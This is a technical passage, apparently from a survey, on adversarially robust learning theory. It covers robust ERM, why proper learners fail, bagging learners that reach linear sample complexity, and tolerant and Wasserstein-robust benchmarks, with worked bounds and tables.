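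Step 3 is an instance of boosting, which combines many moderately accurate classifiers into an accurate one. It requires a classifier with weighted error below 1/3 for every possible weighting, and RERM supplies one. By ordinary learning theory, for each weighting there are n representatives such that any classifier in the class that labels them correctly meets this requirement. Each representative is a version of some training example, so running RERM on those training examples returns a classifier that is right on all their versions, including the n representatives.

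After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of representatives, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are correct on each representative. Randomly sampling on the order of d* of these classifiers can keep this share within 1/18 of its original value at every point simultaneously, so a majority of the sample is still correct. The final vote is therefore correct on every admissible perturbation of every training input.

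The guarantee for new data comes from sample compression. The vote combines about d* classifiers, and n training examples determine each of them, so s training examples, with s of order d·d*, determine the whole vote. If such a vote makes no robust errors on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust risk is at most

(s ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − s)

The other m − s examples act as a test set, and the term s ln m accounts for the m^s possible choices of the s examples. For s = 100, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9.3%. Solving for m gives a sample complexity of

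O( (d·d*/ε) · log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε )

in the realisable setting. In the agnostic setting, ε² replaces ε in the denominators and there are further logarithmic factors.

This bound includes the dual VC dimension d*, which can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, but not the size or shape of the perturbation set. For d = 10, the product d·d* is about 100 if d* is close to d, as it is for halfspaces (classifiers with a flat boundary), but it can reach 20,470 for other classes. The class on which every proper learner fails has d = 1 and d* = 3, so the improper learner needs only about (1/ε) log(1/ε) examples to learn it, ignoring the dependence on δ.

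The computation is far more demanding, since the learner runs RERM on the order of m^d times and needs time and memory on the order of m^(d·d*) for the weights. With 1,000 training examples and d = d* = 3, that is about a billion runs and 10^27 weights. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their learner might not be practical, but see its success as a reason to try bagging and other ensembles.

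### How artificial the counterexample is

The classifiers in the counterexample err at isolated points, while one would expect a real classifier to mislabel whole regions. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) show that the failure also occurs when classifiers mislabel whole regions. They count an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a fixed share of the ball, say 10%. All classifiers in their class mislabel the same region, which fills exactly 10% of each ball and so does not yet count as an error. On selected inputs, each classifier also mislabels a small region of its own, which takes the share above 10%. The class has VC dimension at most 1, and every proper learner fails with the same figures of 1/8 and 1/7. This result depends on the sharp cut-off. If the loss rises gradually with the mislabelled share, minimising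 its average on the sample works for every class of finite VC dimension.

The failure also occurs for natural classes if the perturbation sets can be arbitrary. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) consider linear classifiers in two or more dimensions whose boundary passes within a distance W of the origin. They take a sphere around the origin with a radius slightly larger than W. Every boundary cuts this sphere, so every classifier labels some part of it 1, though perhaps only a small cap. They divide the sphere into pieces, one for each choice of m inputs out of 3m, and make each piece large enough to contain such a cap. All the inputs have true label 0, and the perturbation set U(x) consists of the pieces whose m inputs include x.

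Every classifier then fails on at least m inputs, and for each choice of m inputs, some classifier fails on exactly those. The earlier proof applies with the same constants, 1/8 and 1/7. For m = 2 there are 15 pieces, and each perturbation set consists of five of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that such sets are unlikely to represent any practical attack.

The failure can occur with ordinary balls and a contrived class, or with an ordinary class and contrived perturbation sets. It does not occur for halfspaces with norm balls, where RERM works. Montasser and colleagues left open whether it occurs for any neural network architecture of practical interest.

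Regularity, a property defined by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, helps RERM. A class is regular if, for some fixed radius α and every classifier in the class, each point lies in a ball of radius α on which the classifier's label is constant. Every mislabelled point then lies in a mislabelled ball, and a sufficiently fine grid has a point in every such ball, so the infinite set can be treated much like a finite list. But if the mislabelled point is near the edge of U(x), the ball containing it may extend beyond U(x). RERM therefore has to train on slightly larger sets, and the guarantee compares its robust risk with the lowest achievable on enlarged sets.

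This allowance is not enough for proper learning without regularity or some other condition. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, prove that proper learning can still fail for a class of VC dimension 1 when the perturbation sets are Euclidean balls.

Hanneke and Shaeiri show that if the class has a finite projection number, some proper learner succeeds without any enlargement, although plain RERM may not. The projection number is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. In the realisable setting, the learner needs at most of order (k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. It runs RERM on many subsamples and replaces the majority vote of the resulting classifiers with a member of the class.

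The counterexample violates this condition. In the copy with 3m inputs, at most one classifier differs from the majority at any point, yet no member of the class matches the majority everywhere. The projection number is therefore at least the number of classifiers in the copy, which is 3 for m = 1, 15 for m = 2 and 84 for m = 3. The combined class has an infinite projection number.

### Which problems are robustly learnable

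A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, a classifier that uses both labels fails on every example, so only the two constant classifiers are worth considering. In the realisable setting, a single example is enough to identify the right one, even if the class contains all possible functions and has infinite VC dimension.

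Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for robust learning that applies to each combination of class and perturbation map. They first show why the 2019 learner cannot provide such a condition. That learner uses the perturbation map only at the training inputs, as adversarial training does. The example has 3m pairs of inputs, with one input in each pair labelled 1 and the other 0. Each pair also has a point z that belongs to the perturbation set of only one of its two inputs. For every possible labelling of the points z, the class contains a predictor that produces it and labels the inputs correctly.

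A learner with access to the whole map can work out the right label for each z without training data, but one with access to the map only at m training inputs has to guess for at least two thirds of the pairs. Each guess is wrong with probability 1/2, and a wrong guess causes an error on one of the pair's two inputs, so the average robust risk is at least 2/3 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/6.

Their own learner uses the one-inclusion graph from ordinary learning theory. Each vertex is a way in which the class can label n given points, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at a single point. Giving every edge a direction turns the graph into a learner. If the labels of all points but one are known and both labels remain possible for the last, the learner predicts the label in the labelling that the edge points to. Under attack, the learner receives some z in U(x) instead of x, and different choices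 of z can lead to different graphs and so to different predictions.

The 2022 paper replaces these separate graphs with one global graph.

- Each vertex is a data set of n labelled examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors.
- An edge joins two data sets that share n − 1 examples if their remaining examples have different labels and a common admissible version z.
- The direction of the edge helps to determine which label the learner gives z after training on the n − 1 shared examples.

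These edges represent the same kind of conflict as those in Feige and colleagues' graph, but between whole data sets. When the learner trains on all but one example of a data set, it can err on the omitted example only if one of that example's edges points away from the data set. If at most q examples in any data set have such an edge, the expected robust risk after n − 1 training examples is at most q/n. Choosing the edge directions that minimise q gives a nearly optimal learner. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n.

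This leads to a new dimension, g. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has, under every way of directing its edges, at least one data set with n/3 or more examples that have an outgoing edge. A class is robustly learnable in the realisable setting exactly when g is finite. The number of examples needed is at least of order g/ε and exceeds this by at most squared logarithmic factors, apart from the usual term for δ. When the attacker can turn any input into any other, the graph has no edges for n of 2 or more, so g is at most 1.

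The graph can have infinitely many vertices, which makes g hard to work with. Ashtiani and colleagues noted in 2025 that a simpler characterisation was still missing. The 2019 learner implies that g is at most of order d·d*, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro conjectured that g is at most of order d for every perturbation map, and *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* proved this in 2026.

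They also conjectured that a simpler quantity could replace g. This quantity is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph exists where every data set has an edge for each of its n examples, regardless of the edges' directions. Without an attacker, it equals the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed the conjecture as open in September 2026.

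## Voting over many robust classifiers

The 2019 learner may need of order d·d* examples, up to logarithmic factors, and d* can be exponential in d. In August 2026 Omar Montasser proved that robust learning never costs that much. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, he describes an improper learner that, in the realisable setting, needs only of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

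examples, for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map. This matches ordinary learning up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the same bound independently and published it in September, with a more elementary proof and a sharper result for the agnostic setting.

Both learners train RERM on many different parts of the sample and let the resulting classifiers vote. (Language models contributed to both papers. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri report that their main technical ideas emerged from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.)

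### One vote for every subset

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner is the simpler of the two to describe. Given m training examples, it works as follows.

1. Run RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the sample, including the empty one.
2. For any point z, compute the share of the 2^m classifiers that give z label 1.
3. Output label 1 if this share is at least 1/2, and label 0 otherwise.

The method is called binomial bagging. Bagging is an established technique that trains a learner on random parts of the data and combines the results. A uniformly random subset includes each example independently with probability 1/2.

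The class on which every proper learner fails illustrates the benefit of voting. In the copy with six inputs, all with true label 1, each of the 15 classifiers fails on exactly two inputs, at points that no other classifier mislabels. New examples come from x_1, x_2, x_3 and x_4 with equal probability, so the classifier that fails on x_5 and x_6 makes no errors on them. Suppose the training sample consists of x_1 and x_2, and RERM breaks ties by picking the classifier for which the inputs it fails on have the lowest indices.

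| Subset of the sample | RERM's classifier fails on |
|---|---|
| none | x_1, x_2 |
| x_1 | x_2, x_3 |
| x_2 | x_1, x_3 |
| x_1, x_2 | x_3, x_4 |

A single run of RERM on the whole sample returns the last of these classifiers, which has a robust risk of 1/2. The vote has a robust risk of zero because its four members are all different, so at most one of them is wrong at any given point and the other three outvote it.

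### At most 60d mistakes

The general proof bounds the number of leave-one-out mistakes. Take any m examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. For each example x_i, build the vote from the other m − 1 examples and check whether it correctly labels every admissible version of x_i. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that at most 60d examples fail this check, for every such sample and every perturbation map.

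1. For each of the q mistakes, fix one witness: a point z_i in U(x_i) that the vote without example i mislabels.
2. Half of all 2^m subsets omit example i, and their classifiers are the ones that vote once it is gone. Since this vote is wrong at z_i, at least half of those classifiers are wrong there. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that errs at z_i.
3. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier therefore errs on at least q/4 witnesses. If a share s of the subsets produce classifiers with q/5 or more errors, the average is at most s·q + (1 − s)·q/5. Hence s is at least 1/16.
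4. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class labels the q witnesses in at most (eq/d)^d ways (if q is at least d), so there are at most that many patterns of errors.
5. By the pigeonhole principle, at least one pattern with q/5 or more errors comes from 2^m / (16 · (eq/d)^d) or more different subsets.
6. If a subset contains example i, RERM returns a classifier that is right on every version of x_i, including z_i. A subset whose classifier errs at z_i must therefore omit example i. All the subsets behind the pattern in step 5 omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets can do that.

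Steps 5 and 6 give a lower and an upper limit for the same number of subsets. Together they require

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 · 163^d, so the inequality fails for every d ≥ 1. It also fails for larger q, because the left side grows exponentially in q while the right side grows only as a power of q. Therefore q < 60d.

The inequality also has an information-theoretic interpretation. An error at z_i means that the coin flip for example i came up "omit". A classifier with q/5 errors therefore fixes the outcomes of q/5 coin flips, but the class has only (eq/d)^d patterns, which can encode only d · log2(eq/d) bits. A large number of errors would require more bits than a class of VC dimension d can encode.

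### One witness for each input

The proof uses the perturbation set twice. In step 1 the set supplies the witness z_i, and in step 6 it ensures that RERM was right at z_i whenever example i was in the subset. The count in step 4 involves q points, one for each mistake, so it doesn't matter whether a witness comes from a set of two points or from an infinite ball.

The earlier argument for a single run of RERM must count labellings of all mk versions because each classifier can fail at a different version. In the six-input example, three of the four classifiers fail on x_3, each at a different point. A vote fails only at a point where at least half of its members fail. One such point per input is enough to show that the vote fails, and that point stays fixed while the proof considers all the subsets.

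### From mistakes to robust risk

Draw m examples, train the vote on all but the last, and test it on the last. Every example is equally likely to be in that position, so the expected robust risk is at most 60d/m. For d = 10 the limit is 600 mistakes:

| Examples, m | Upper bound on expected robust risk |
|---|---|
| 600 or fewer | vacuous |
| 6,000 | 10% |
| 60,000 | 1% |

The constant 60 is a round figure that works for every d. For d = 10, the inequality fails at q = 349, so the same proof gives a limit of 348 mistakes and a bound of 1% at 34,800 examples.

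For a short list of edits, the vote's bound is no better than that of a single run of RERM. With d = 10, a target of 10% and 100 versions of each input, 3,625 examples are enough for RERM with 95% confidence. The vote's bound is 6,000 examples, and it guarantees only the average over training samples. But for the ball of 8 grey levels around a CIFAR-10 photograph, the vote's bound stays at 6,000, while RERM's rises to about 2.5 million.

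A bound on the average risk over training samples allows some samples to give much worse results. Markov's inequality turns it into a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, but multiplies the bound by 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this factor by building a separate vote from the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, then taking the majority of these votes. If the final majority errs at some z, at least half of the separate votes err at the same z, so its robust loss is at most twice their average. Each separate vote can also be tested on the next example in the sample, which was not used to build it. Combining these tests with the leave-one-out bound shows that the average risk of the separate votes, and therefore the risk of the final majority, is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ.

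### Exchanging the supremum and the average

Montasser's learner replaces subsets with bootstrap samples, which can contain the same example several times.

1. Pick a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run RERM on them.

The output is the majority vote of N such classifiers, where N is of order d* + log(1/δ).

His analysis compares two quantities. Let h_S be the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample S. For a test example (x, y), consider

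average over S of [ sup over z in U(x) of 1{h_S(z) ≠ y} ]

sup over z in U(x) of [ average over S of 1{h_S(z) ≠ y} ]

In the first expression, the attacker picks z after seeing the classifier. The mean of this expression over test examples is the expected robust risk of a single run of RERM, which can remain at 1/4 or more at any sample size. In the second expression, the attacker must pick one z to use against all the classifiers, as when facing a vote.

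Three of the four classifiers in the table fail somewhere in the perturbation set of x_3, so the first quantity is 3/4 at x_3. The second is 1/4, because no two of them fail at the same point. Averaged over x_1 to x_4, the first quantity is 1/2 and the second is 1/4.

Montasser shows that the second quantity is usually small by fixing one version φ(x) in U(x) for every input x before the sample is drawn. If the attacker always chooses φ(x), robust learning reduces to ordinary learning, because RERM classifies φ(x) correctly for every training input and composing the classifiers with a fixed φ cannot raise the VC dimension above d.

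*Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) and *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) give a result about ordinary learning that applies here. If two classifiers are trained on independent samples of size m, and each makes no errors on its own sample, the probability that both err on the same new example is at most c · d/m, for a universal constant c. An older bound on the error of one classifier would also work, but it would add a factor of log(m/d).

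The same limit c · d/m holds for every φ, including the most damaging one, where φ(x) is a version of x mislabelled by the largest possible share of classifiers, or by a share arbitrarily close to it. This φ may depend on the distribution and on RERM, but not on the sample. The probability that both classifiers err at φ(x) is the average of the squared share, so the share exceeds a level θ on at most a fraction c · d/(θ²m) of new examples. At θ = 1/2, this bounds the robust risk of a vote over the classifiers from all possible samples.

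A real learner has only one sample, so Montasser applies the same result to the uniform distribution on the training examples. A bootstrap sample is a set of independent draws from this distribution. When m − 1 draws come from m examples, they miss any given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. RERM correctly classifies all versions of the examples drawn, so only bootstrap samples that miss example i can lead to errors on its versions. As with the half of the subsets that omit example i, this limits leave-one-out mistakes to order d.

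### How many times to run RERM

With 1,000 training examples there are about 10^301 subsets, so nobody can run the exact subset vote. A random selection of on the order of d* classifiers is enough, as in the last step of the 2019 learner, because their vote share is within 1/4 of the full share at every point simultaneously.

A nearly even vote could still flip, so both proofs also count as bad the examples that the full vote gets right by too narrow a margin. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, an example is bad if at least a quarter of the votes at some witness are wrong. The limit on bad examples is still of order d, with a larger constant.

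Montasser's learner makes on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM in total. The random version of Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner makes on the order of d* + log(m/δ) calls for each value of t. The 2019 learner makes on the order of m^d calls, and its boosting rounds must run one after another because each depends on the classifiers chosen before it. The new learners can run all their RERM calls in parallel.

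In ordinary learning, three runs are enough. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that a single classifier without training errors provably cannot always reach the optimal expected error. The majority vote of three, each trained on a third of the data, does reach it. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that the same vote is optimal with high probability too. (Their bound has a constant of 10 million, so for d = 10 and δ = 0.05 it is vacuous up to about 130 million examples. Results that are optimal up to constants can be very far from practical sample sizes.)

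No fixed number of RERM calls suffices for robust learning. For every d and every sample size m, Montasser constructs a family of classes with VC dimension d and dual VC dimension d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. If a learner can access the class only through RERM and makes at most d* − 1 calls, then for at least one class in the family there is a realisable distribution on which its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For d = 10, 2,046 calls can be too few, however large the sample.

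The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows why. The class contains many classifiers f_1, f_2, f_3, ..., and at every point at most one of them disagrees with the rest. Suppose the learner makes two calls and receives f_1 and f_2. There is a point u that every classifier except f_1 labels 1, and a point v that every classifier except f_2 labels 0.

| Classifier | Label of u | Label of v |
|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 0 | 0 |
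| f_2 | 1 | 1 |
| All others, including the perfect one | 1 | 0 |

Each of the two known classifiers gives u and v the same label, so no combination of their outputs can determine which point should have label 1. The construction repeats this arrangement in many separate regions and shuffles the points within each, so training examples from one region do not help in another. The learner has to guess, and its expected robust risk is above 0.49. With a third classifier it would not have to guess, since the majority vote of f_1, f_2 and f_3 is correct at both points.

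For larger d, each point may have up to 2^d − 1 exceptions. Any collection of 2^(d+1) − 2 returned classifiers splits into two halves of 2^d − 1 classifiers each, which take the places of f_1 and f_2.

In this construction, with d = 1 and m = 10, the class has about 10^38 classifiers, and a typical perturbation set has about as many points. Sets of moderate size could not produce the same failure. If each example has a finite list of k perturbed versions, one call to RERM works once the sample is of order d log(k)/ε, so log k has to grow in proportion to m for a single call to keep failing. Extra data can therefore replace extra calls when the sets are finite, but may not when they are infinite.

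### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic setting, RERM can err on examples that its training subset contains, and step 6 of the counting proof breaks down. Montasser handles this with a reduction from the 2019 work. One call to RERM finds the largest part of the sample on which some classifier makes no robust errors, and boosting then combines several bagged votes on that part. Let R* be the lowest robust risk in the class. The learner's robust risk exceeds R* by at most a constant times

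√( (d log² m + log(1/δ)) / m )

Hanneke and Shaeiri remove the logarithmic factor and obtain a bound that improves as R* falls:

robust risk ≤ R* + C · ( √( R* (d + log(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m )

This also matches ordinary learning up to a constant. The table compares the two excess terms for d = 10, δ = 0.05 and m = 100,000, with all unspecified constants set to 1, so only the pattern is meaningful.

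| Lowest robust risk, R* | Montasser | Hanneke and Shaeiri |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 0.37% |
| 20% | 11.5% | 0.52% |

A simple majority vote is too crude for this result. Let p_i be the share of classifiers trained without example i that are wrong at the worst allowed perturbation of x_i. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the sum of the p_i is at most the best classifier's number of robust errors on the sample, plus an overhead. A majority vote errs wherever p_i is at least 1/2, so it could err on twice as many examples as this sum.

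Suppose instead that the learner gives label 1 when the share of votes for it reaches a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. It then errs on example i with probability exactly p_i. At least one fixed threshold must do as well as the random one on average. The learner sets aside a third of the sample and uses it to look for a good threshold.

The overhead is of order √(dm) and comes from the Rademacher complexity of the class on the witnesses, again with one witness for each example. Ignoring a small initial part of every p_i makes the overhead independent of m, and a suitable choice of that part's size at the end of the proof gives the dependence on R*.

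The bound still depends on the perturbation set through R*. For thresholds on the unit interval, R* is 2r, so doubling the radius r multiplies the main excess term by √2. The cruder bound of order √((d + log(1/δ))/m) covers every value of R*, so it does not show this effect.

### Tolerance and input dimension

The new bounds also improve on results that gave the learner an easier benchmark. In the work of Ashtiani and colleagues from 2025, the attacker can move an input by up to r, but the learner only has to match the lowest robust risk in the class for balls of radius (1 + γ)r. The best sample bound for this relaxed problem contained the term

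d · D · log(1 + 1/γ) / ε

where D is the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and γ = 0.1, the factor D · log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400, and it tends to infinity as γ approaches zero. Montasser's bound for the realisable setting contains neither D nor γ, and it holds at γ = 0, where the learner competes under the attacker's own perturbation set.

Input dimension can still affect the sample bound through d. Halfspaces in D dimensions have a VC dimension of D + 1, so their bound grows with D whether or not there is an attacker.

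### Conditions and exceptions

The learner must know the perturbation map, at least at the training inputs, because RERM needs it to compute the robust loss. The learner must also run RERM exactly, because step 6 of the counting proof requires RERM's classifier to be correct on every version of every example in its subset. Adversarial training can miss a version that the network misclassifies, so the guarantee does not cover a vote over adversarially trained networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether such votes would still reduce the overfitting seen in adversarial training.

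Exact RERM can require heavy computation or be impossible. According to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), earlier work has established computational gaps between ordinary and robust learning, and there are hardness results for proper robust learning of halfspaces with agnostic noise. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the perturbation sets for solving RERM efficiently over halfspaces in the realisable setting. Montasser's result yields an efficient robust learner when an efficient RERM exists and d* is moderate, as it is for halfspaces and for networks of threshold units (where it is polynomial in d).

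In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) study computable learners, meaning those a computer could run, however slowly. They show that a class can be learnable by a computable learner without an attacker, and robustly learnable in principle, yet not robustly learnable by any computable learner. They also show that a computable learner can succeed at robust learning even when the robust loss cannot be computed.

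The vote is usually not a member of the class, and because proper learners can fail, no general method can avoid this. These theorems give no guarantee for a learner that must output a single halfspace or network. Using the vote also requires storing all its members and running them on every test input.

For a particular class and map, d/ε can greatly overstate the amount of data needed. Montasser and colleagues give the example of halfspaces through the origin in a space with infinitely many features, where the attacker can change all but ten features. The VC dimension is infinite, so the new bounds do not apply. But a learner can discard the features the attacker controls and fit a halfspace to the other ten, which takes of order 10/ε examples in the realisable setting. The learner would need even fewer examples if the attacker controlled more features.

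The voting learners can use more examples than necessary because, like the 2019 learner, they use the map only at the training inputs. In the 2022 example with pairs of inputs, a learner with access to the whole map needs no data, but both voting learners can need more than d/3 examples to bring the average robust risk below 1/6.

The match with ordinary learning is also a worst-case result, based on each problem's hardest distribution. On a fixed distribution, ordinary learning may need far fewer than d/ε examples while robust learning needs many more, as happens with two Gaussian classes.

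## Comparing with a larger, an averaged or an unknown perturbation set

Before the 2026 bounds, researchers found simpler learners and smaller bounds on the number of samples needed by comparing the learner with classifiers evaluated against a slightly larger perturbation set, or by averaging over sampled perturbations instead of taking the worst one. Others studied a harder problem, in which the learner doesn't know the perturbation set and has to learn from successful attacks.

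### Tolerance

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, introduced the tolerant benchmark, in which a learner facing attacks of radius r only has to match the lowest robust risk for radius (1 + γ)r. They argue that nobody knows the right radius exactly, so there is little point in matching the optimum for one particular value.

How much this raises the benchmark depends on the distribution. For thresholds on the unit interval with r = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the benchmark rises from 10% to 11%. If there are only two inputs, equally likely, with different labels and 2.1r apart, it rises from zero to 50%. A threshold halfway between them has zero robust risk at radius r because their balls of that radius do not overlap. At radius 1.1r the balls overlap, so the best possible robust risk is 50%, which a constant classifier achieves without any training.

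### Finitely many points in place of a ball

If some slack is allowed, a finite list of points can replace the ball. In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues used a grid that has a point within γr of every location in the input space. The learner rounds each test input to the nearest grid point and classifies that point.

1. The attacker replaces x with some z at most r away.
2. Rounding moves z by at most γr, to a grid point within (1 + γ)r of x.
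3. If a classifier is right on all grid points within (1 + γ)r of x, then with rounding it is right on the whole ball of radius r.
4. A classifier that is right on the whole ball of radius (1 + γ)r is also right on those grid points.

The rounded classifier's robust risk at radius r is therefore at most the original classifier's risk on the grid points, which is at most the original classifier's robust risk at radius (1 + γ)r. RERM uses only a finite list, so the O(d log k) bound applies.

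A comparison of volumes limits the number of points. Pick points in a ball of radius r one at a time, each more than γr from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every location in the ball is then within γr of a chosen point. The balls of radius γr/2 around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius (1 + γ/2)r. There can be at most

((1 + γ/2) / (γ/2))^D = (1 + 2/γ)^D

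of them. For D = 2 and γ = 0.1 this is 21², or 441 points.

The learner sees z but not the x it came from, so all inputs must share one grid. The relevant points are then those within (1 + γ)r of x, and the same comparison gives (3 + 2/γ)^D. The table uses γ = 0.1, which gives 529 for D = 2. As before, it also uses d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 in the realisable setting.

| Input dimension D | log2 of the points covering one ball | log2 k with a shared grid | Training examples sufficient for RERM |
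|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 4,144 |
| 3,072 | 13,493 | 13,896 | 2.8 million |

So log k becomes D log(1 + 2/γ), up to a constant factor. It no longer depends on the radius r, because doubling r at the same γ only makes the grid coarser. The input dimension D has by far the largest effect. The slack γ has a mild effect, as reducing it from 10% to 0.1% multiplies log k by 2.4.

Allowing a tolerance does not shorten the list of perturbations for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Counting grey levels directly at a radius of 8 gave a log2 k of 12,557. With γ = 0.1, the rounding distance is 0.8 of a grey level, which is smaller than the one-level step between pixel values. The tolerant count has the advantage of staying the same for 16-bit or real-valued pixels.

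### Learners that use the slack

The first learner of Ashtiani and colleagues from 2022 does not need RERM, only an ordinary learner that ignores the attacker.

1. Move each training input to a random point within (1 + γ)r of it and keep the label.
2. Train the ordinary learner on the moved inputs.
3. Label a test input z by the majority label in the ball of radius γr around z.

This resembles the common practice of adding noise in training and smoothing the classifier afterwards. In Euclidean space, the small ball in step 3 has a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^D of the volume of the large ball in step 1. If the trained classifier errs on less than a third of that fraction of the large ball, it errs on less than a third of every small ball around a point the attacker can reach, so every majority vote is correct. The ordinary error therefore has to be smaller than ε by a factor of 3(1 + 1/γ)^D. For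 γ = 0.1, that factor is 363 in two dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions it has 3,200 digits.

Without tolerance, the method fails on a very easy problem with two inputs. One is at −1 with label 1, the other is at 1 with label 0, and the attacker can move each by any distance less than 1. Only a threshold at exactly 0 separates the two perturbation sets, and random perturbations never determine that position.

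The same paper removes the exponential factor with boosting. The error on random perturbations falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the final smoothing step works after a number of rounds proportional to D.

The 2025 learner of Ashtiani and colleagues is simpler. It runs RERM once at radius (1 + γ)r and then smooths the result over balls of radius γr. In the construction where proper learners fail, each classifier errs only at isolated points, and smoothing removes these errors because an isolated point doesn't change the majority label around it. The output is "almost proper" because its label at any point is the majority label that a member of the class gives nearby. A step like this is necessary because learners that must output a member of the class can fail even with tolerance. The version with a grid and rounding also works in the agnostic setting.

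Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep the output inside the class by assuming regularity, which rules out isolated errors. Their perturbation sets can have any shape, and their slack is a fixed distance t rather than a share of the radius. The learner enlarges every set by a random distance of up to t and runs RERM on the enlarged sets. The lowest empirical robust risk rises by at most 1 as the enlargement grows from zero to t, so it can jump sharply at only a few distances, and a random choice probably avoids them. With this kind of slack, the sample bound again depends on the size of the set, but only through a logarithm.

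In the table, w is the largest diameter of a perturbation set. The bounds leave out constants, δ terms outside the main logarithm and, in most rows, further logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Setting | Output | Sufficient sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashtiani and colleagues, 2022, noise and smoothing | Realisable | Improper | (d/ε) · (1 + 1/γ)^O(D) |
| Ashtiani and colleagues, 2022, boosting | Agnostic | Improper | d · D · log(1 + 1/γ) / ε² |
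| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022 | Agnostic, regular class | Proper | d · D · log(D·w/(εδt)) / ε² |
| Ashtiani and colleagues, 2025, smoothing | Realisable | Almost proper | d · (log d + D · log(1 + 1/γ)) / ε |
| Ashtiani and colleagues, 2025, rounding | Agnostic | Almost proper | d · D · (log(1 + 1/γ) + log D) / ε² |

The result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues covers linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin. They had shown that proper learning can fail for this class without tolerance. The result does require RERM, and they prove that a learner that can only draw random points from the perturbation sets may need on the order of (w/t)^D draws.

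Unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed. In the realisable setting, Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM on every possible labelling of n unlabelled inputs and keep the classifiers that make no robust errors. A small labelled sample then selects one of them. The number of classifiers kept is at most of order n^q, where q is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while giving each input's whole perturbation set a single label. The number of labels required is of order q log(n)/ε², up to the term for δ. Enlarging the perturbation sets can only reduce q, so a stronger attacker can lower this bound on labelled data. (Trying all 2^n labellings is feasible only for very small n.)

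The 2026 bound of order d/ε holds without tolerance, so tolerance no longer reduces the number of training examples needed. It still reduces the number of RERM runs to one, where a learner may otherwise need d* or more, and the learner stores a single classifier instead of a vote over many. Smoothing adds some work at test time, when the learner has to sample points around each input.

### Training budgets above the test budget

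RERM-and-smooth trains at a larger radius than the one the attacker uses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, arrive at similar advice for image classifiers. (Developers of language models face a comparable choice when they decide how long the adversarial text in training should be.)

In their training objective, the attacker's budget limits a kind of average distance over the whole training set, the Wasserstein distance, so the attacker can move some images farther than others. A second budget, ρ, lets the attacker change the weights of the examples, which allows for the difference between the sample and the true distribution. The theorem says that the expected worst-case loss on new data at radius r is at most the training loss with budget r + σ, for any σ > 0, with probability at least

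1 − e^(−ρm) · (4/τ)^N

Here τ is proportional to σ when the average distance is an ordinary mean, and N is the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover all possible examples. The slack again makes a finite cover possible, but the cover is now of the entire input space, and the bound depends on N rather than its logarithm. The bound is informative only with more than N · ln(4/τ)/ρ training examples.

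Liu and colleagues consider this less demanding than it looks, because natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. Even so, if the images filled a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a slack of one grey level would make N more than 10^62. The theorem gives a reason for some extra training budget but does not determine how much to use with 50,000 images.

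Their experiments do not resolve that question either. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 grey levels and attacked them at three radii with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks.

| Attack radius in grey levels | Accuracy, standard adversarial training | Accuracy, Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41.6% | 44.1% |
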